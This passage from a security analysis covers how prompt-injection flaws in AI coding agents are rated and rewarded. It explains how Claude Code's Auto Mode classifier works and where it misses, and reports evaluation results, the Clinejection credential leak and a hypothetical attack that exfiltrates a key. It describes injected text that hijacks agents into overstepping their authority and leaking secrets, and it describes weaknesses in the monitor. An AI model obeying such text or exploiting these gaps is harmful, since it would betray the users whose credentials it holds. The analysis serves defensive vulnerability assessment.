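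The rule is reasonable for a developer who turned the mode on to save time and planned to review the edits afterwards. She knew edits would be made without her approval. She may not have known a harmful edit could run before she reviewed it, but the policy and the product's documentation both describe what the mode does.

The rule covers only what the mode allows. If Claude Code edited a file outside the folder, or ran a command without showing the required dialog, it would have acted without her permission. Such a report would resemble the reports of skipped approvals that Anthropic accepts in Manual mode.

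It fits less well when somebody else turned the mode on. According to Anthropic's documentation, a project's settings file can start a session in any mode except Auto Mode and the mode that bypasses permission checks. A developer may therefore be working in auto-accept mode because a colleague, or the stranger who wrote the project, selected it, though she can see the mode in the status bar.

### What Auto Mode checks

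Auto Mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic, by November it was the default on every plan for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in version 2.1.283 and later. Sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a user starts in Auto Mode by default.

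Claude Code takes each action through a fixed order, and the first step that applies decides the outcome:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A rule to deny an action blocks it, and a rule to ask brings up a dialog. A narrow allow rule lets the action through, but Auto Mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit any program.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the working folder.
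3. It sends nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.

Auto Mode's classifier never checks edits to ordinary project files, even if another program will run those files later. Auto-accept mode has the same gap. Claude Code makes an exception for files that control the agent itself or run when a terminal starts.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the web pages and files the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. A separate check scans incoming content and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection.

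The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower pass, in which the model reasons about what the user authorised. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of actions in which the agent had really overstepped.

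In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, the classifier took the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. A product makes the same mistake when it treats trust in a folder as consent to everything inside it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An unattended run usually has no user to ask. In the March design, such a run ended at that point, but according to the current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action. Hostile instructions may therefore get more attempts in an unattended run than in one a person is watching.

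### What the evaluations measured

Anthropic has published results from several tests of Auto Mode.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents overstepping in real sessions, March | 52 actions | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, March | 1,000 attempts | Missed 5.7% |
| Ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, March | 10,000 actions | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 commands | Missed 11% |
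| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, August | Not stated | Missed 7%, down from 12% |
| Prompt injections by Trajectory Labs, August | 720 attempts | None succeeded |

The 1,053 commands come from Anthropic's study of manual approval, in which paid testers refused 13.6% of them. Auto Mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so adding a person behind the classifier would have achieved very little in this test. But these commands were plainly dangerous, and an attacker would try to make a dangerous command look routine.

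Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful ones, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate of 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so it probably makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate in ordinary use.

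Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models running in Auto Mode, and none worked. This is the most impressive result, but it is the least informative about the classifier because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With permission checks bypassed and no further safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The evaluators had also refined their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who refined them against a current model might do better.

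OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the same test, with attacks succeeding 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures. Willison, who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, calls Anthropic's claims big and says he "would love to believe" them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto Mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

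These figures would not directly change a CVSS score, but under OWASP's AIVSS they are a reason to treat Auto Mode as more than a weak mitigation. Miss rates range from zero to 17% depending on the test, so an analyst should use the rate from the test that most closely matches the attack being assessed.

### Whether Auto Mode is a security boundary

Anthropic's page on permission modes warns that Auto Mode "does not guarantee safety", and the company's guide to isolation describes the mode's classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". For unattended runs, the guide recommends adding a container or virtual machine to limit what the agent can reach if the classifier is wrong. When permission checks are bypassed altogether, the guide says users should always isolate the agent. According to the guide, the built-in sandbox isn't enough by itself for a fully unattended run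 in either mode, because it covers only shell commands.

On 26 August, within two weeks of the new default, Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red published a laboratory demonstration in which hostile code ran on a computer while Claude Opus 5 was in Auto Mode. He says Anthropic closed his report as informative. By his account, the company considered Auto Mode a best-effort classifier that isn't meant to catch determined multi-step attacks, and regarded isolation and network limits as the real boundary.

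Anthropic has a good argument that an individual miss by the classifier is not a vulnerability. It has published the classifier's error rates, so a miss doesn't break a promise Anthropic made. If every miss counted as a vulnerability, there would always be more to report, and the March and August tests alone would provide well over a hundred.

The argument is weaker from the user's side, because many users never chose to replace the dialog. Anthropic replaced it by default and told them that the replacement matched or outperformed manual review. Anthropic's May policy doesn't mention Auto Mode and still welcomes reports of commands that get past the permission dialog. A command that runs without the user's approval might therefore count as a vulnerability in Manual mode and as an expected error in Auto Mode.

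A researcher can separate the classifier's misjudgements from failures in the ordinary code around it. If Claude Code ignored a rule denying an action, or failed to send a command to the classifier before running it when the documentation says it should, that would violate a definite guarantee. A researcher could demonstrate such a failure as reliably as a missing dialog.

### Clinejection

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added an AI agent to their GitHub project to sort the problem reports, or issues, that users submit. The agent ran automatically on each new issue, with broad privileges. The Hacker News reported that hostile text in an issue could lead the agent to expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw and named it *Clinejection*, says anyone with a GitHub account could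 exploit it until 9 February 2026.

By Cline's own account, Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, and Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of the tool.

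That version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Cline calls the added software benign. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News that he considered the overall impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

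The public records differ on how serious this was. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in OSV (2026), rates the release Low and assigns it no weakness type. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) rates it Critical, files it under malicious code and lists no CVE. Another OSV (2026) entry treats the release as malware. A Low rating makes sense for what the package did, but an intruder with that credential could have published something that warranted a Critical rating.

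All three records concern the release and don't rate the flaw in the issue-sorting agent, which is the part that involves user interaction in an AI system. The right User Interaction value for that flaw is None, because the agent read each issue as it arrived and no maintainer had to open it, ask about it or approve anything. This unattended processing made the attack zero-click in the strictest sense. The developers who received OpenClaw did have to install or update Cline, but that was in a later step of the attack, which used a stolen credential.

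The maintainers' decision to set up the agent was a precondition. They made it for their own reasons before any attack, and every later attacker could rely on it.

### One finding under four kinds of approval

In a hypothetical case, a developer downloads a stranger's project to evaluate it and asks her agent to get its tests running. Hostile text in the project leads the agent to request an action that would send an access key from her computer to an outside address. A researcher runs this scenario 50 times, and the agent makes the request in 20 of the runs.

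To classify the finding, the researcher records every action a person took, what the product showed and when, the settings, the damage and the success rate. In every case, the attacker learns one secret, an access key, and changes nothing. The key is sensitive enough that the loss of confidentiality counts as high. The scores assume a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges.

The researcher tests three versions on the developer's computer. In the fourth version, an outsider submits the same text as a proposed change, and the team's build system starts the agent with an allow rule that happens to cover the action.

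| | Accurate approval | Misleading approval | Automatic approval | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human acts | Opens the project, asks for tests, approves sending the key | Opens the project, asks for tests, approves a test | Opens the project, asks for tests | None after setup |
| Shown before the action | The key file and the outside address | A request to run a test | Nothing | Nothing |
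| Setting | Manual mode | Manual mode | Auto Mode, by default | Allow rule added by the team |
| Key sent, out of 50 runs | Up to 20, if she approves | Up to 20, if she approves | 5, after the classifier blocks 15 | 20 |
| User interaction in 4.0 | Active | Passive | Passive | None |
| Score in 4.0 | 6.9, Medium | 7.1, High | 7.1, High | 8.7, High |
| Score in 3.1 | 6.5, Medium | 6.5, Medium | 6.5, Medium | 7.5, High |

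Version 3.1 gives the first three cases the same score because each needs the developer to do something. An analyst who didn't count opening the project and asking for tests as user interaction would raise the automatic case to 7.5. Version 4.0 rates the accurate dialog Medium and the misleading one High, but their scores differ by only 0.2.

The chance of a bounty varies much more. Under GitHub's rule, the accurate case counts as the developer's own decision and wouldn't qualify. Vendors disagree about the misleading case. Google fixed such a flaw after Wiz reported it, while Anthropic placed Wiz's report outside its threat model.

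When approval is automatic, the assessment depends on what the vendor promised. GitHub's rule is based on whether an action took effect without the confirmation it normally requires, and in this mode it normally requires none. Rehberger's experience suggests that Anthropic would close the report as informative. If the researcher used auto-accept mode instead and the harm came from an edited project file, the user would be responsible under Anthropic's policy.

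The unattended case has the highest score, but the agent vendor may not be responsible for it. The team wrote the allow rule and gave the agent access to a secret, much as Cline's maintainers gave their agent broad privileges, so the researcher should report the flaw to the team. If the build system belonged to one of Anthropic's own projects, Anthropic's policy would treat the flaw as non-core unless it also affected something more important.

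The attacker needs less from the victim with each case, yet a vendor has reasons to reject every report except the misleading one. A rejection may therefore mean only that the user or team had already given the permission the attack used, and doesn't show that the attack is hard to carry out.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

A language model can respond differently to the same text, so an attack that succeeds once may fail on later attempts. One success proves that the attack is possible, but a useful report also gives the number of attempts and how many failed. It specifies the model, product version and mode, and counts an attempt as a success only if the final harm occurs. In the invented case, the agent requested the action in 40% of runs, but the key left the computer in only 10% of the automatic runs. Reporting 40% as the success rate would overstate the danger fourfold.

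Success rates estimated from small samples are imprecise. With five successes in 50 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Rehberger's demonstration used five runs, and Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a security vendor's commentary, points out that such a test can show that an attack path worked but not how likely readers are to be compromised.

Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But they came from 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If each scenario is counted only once, attacks might still succeed in as many as 4% of similar scenarios.

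CVSS has no metric for a success rate. In version 3.1, low attack complexity means that an attacker can expect repeatable success, so an analyst could argue for high complexity when an attack works only some of the time. That would lower the score for the unattended case from 7.5 to 5.9. In version 4.0, FIRST's examples under Attack Requirements include a race between two processes that an attacker may have to attempt several times to win. Attacking an unpredictable model is quite similar.

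Failed attempts matter less if the attacker can try again. At a success rate of 10%, she has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. She can make that many in an afternoon against an agent that reads every new issue, so low complexity is the right value. If the target is a developer who opens the project once and deletes it, she gets only one chance, and there is a better case for a deduction. In both cases, the report should state the success rate next to the score, because the next model update may change it.

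Bounty programmes differ on how reliably an attack must work. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a hijack to succeed at least half the time, so it would exclude both the automatic case at 10% and the unattended one at 40%. Anthropic's policy sets no minimum rate but requires detailed steps that its staff can reproduce. A researcher whose attack works one time in ten should tell Anthropic how many attempts to expect, because staff may otherwise close the report after two failed tries.

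### Default and optional settings

FIRST has analysts assume the configuration that an attack needs, so a flaw that affects every customer can receive the same base score as one that affects only customers who turned off a protection. The second flaw's score is accurate for those customers but overstates the risk to everyone else. An advisory should score the two configurations separately, because an average would not describe any real system.

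In an unattended run with no mode set and no allow rules, Claude Code version 2.1.302 or later refuses the action, so the key stays where it is and there is nothing to score. With the team's allow rule in place, the finding scores 8.7. An advisory should give both results and name the allow rule, so that teams can check whether they have such a rule.

Vendors sometimes treat a non-default setting as a reason to dismiss a report, as Microsoft did in part with Checkmarx, but such settings can be widely used. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The first time a user starts an interactive session with the checks bypassed, Claude Code has her accept responsibility for what happens without them. That is a firmer basis for holding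 her to the choice than a default she never selected.

Defaults also change. At the start of August 2026, a mistake by Auto Mode's classifier affected only people who had turned the mode on. Two weeks later, the same mistake affected new sessions on several plans, and by November it affected new sessions on every plan. An advisory that says "default configuration" should therefore give the product version, the plan and the date of the test.
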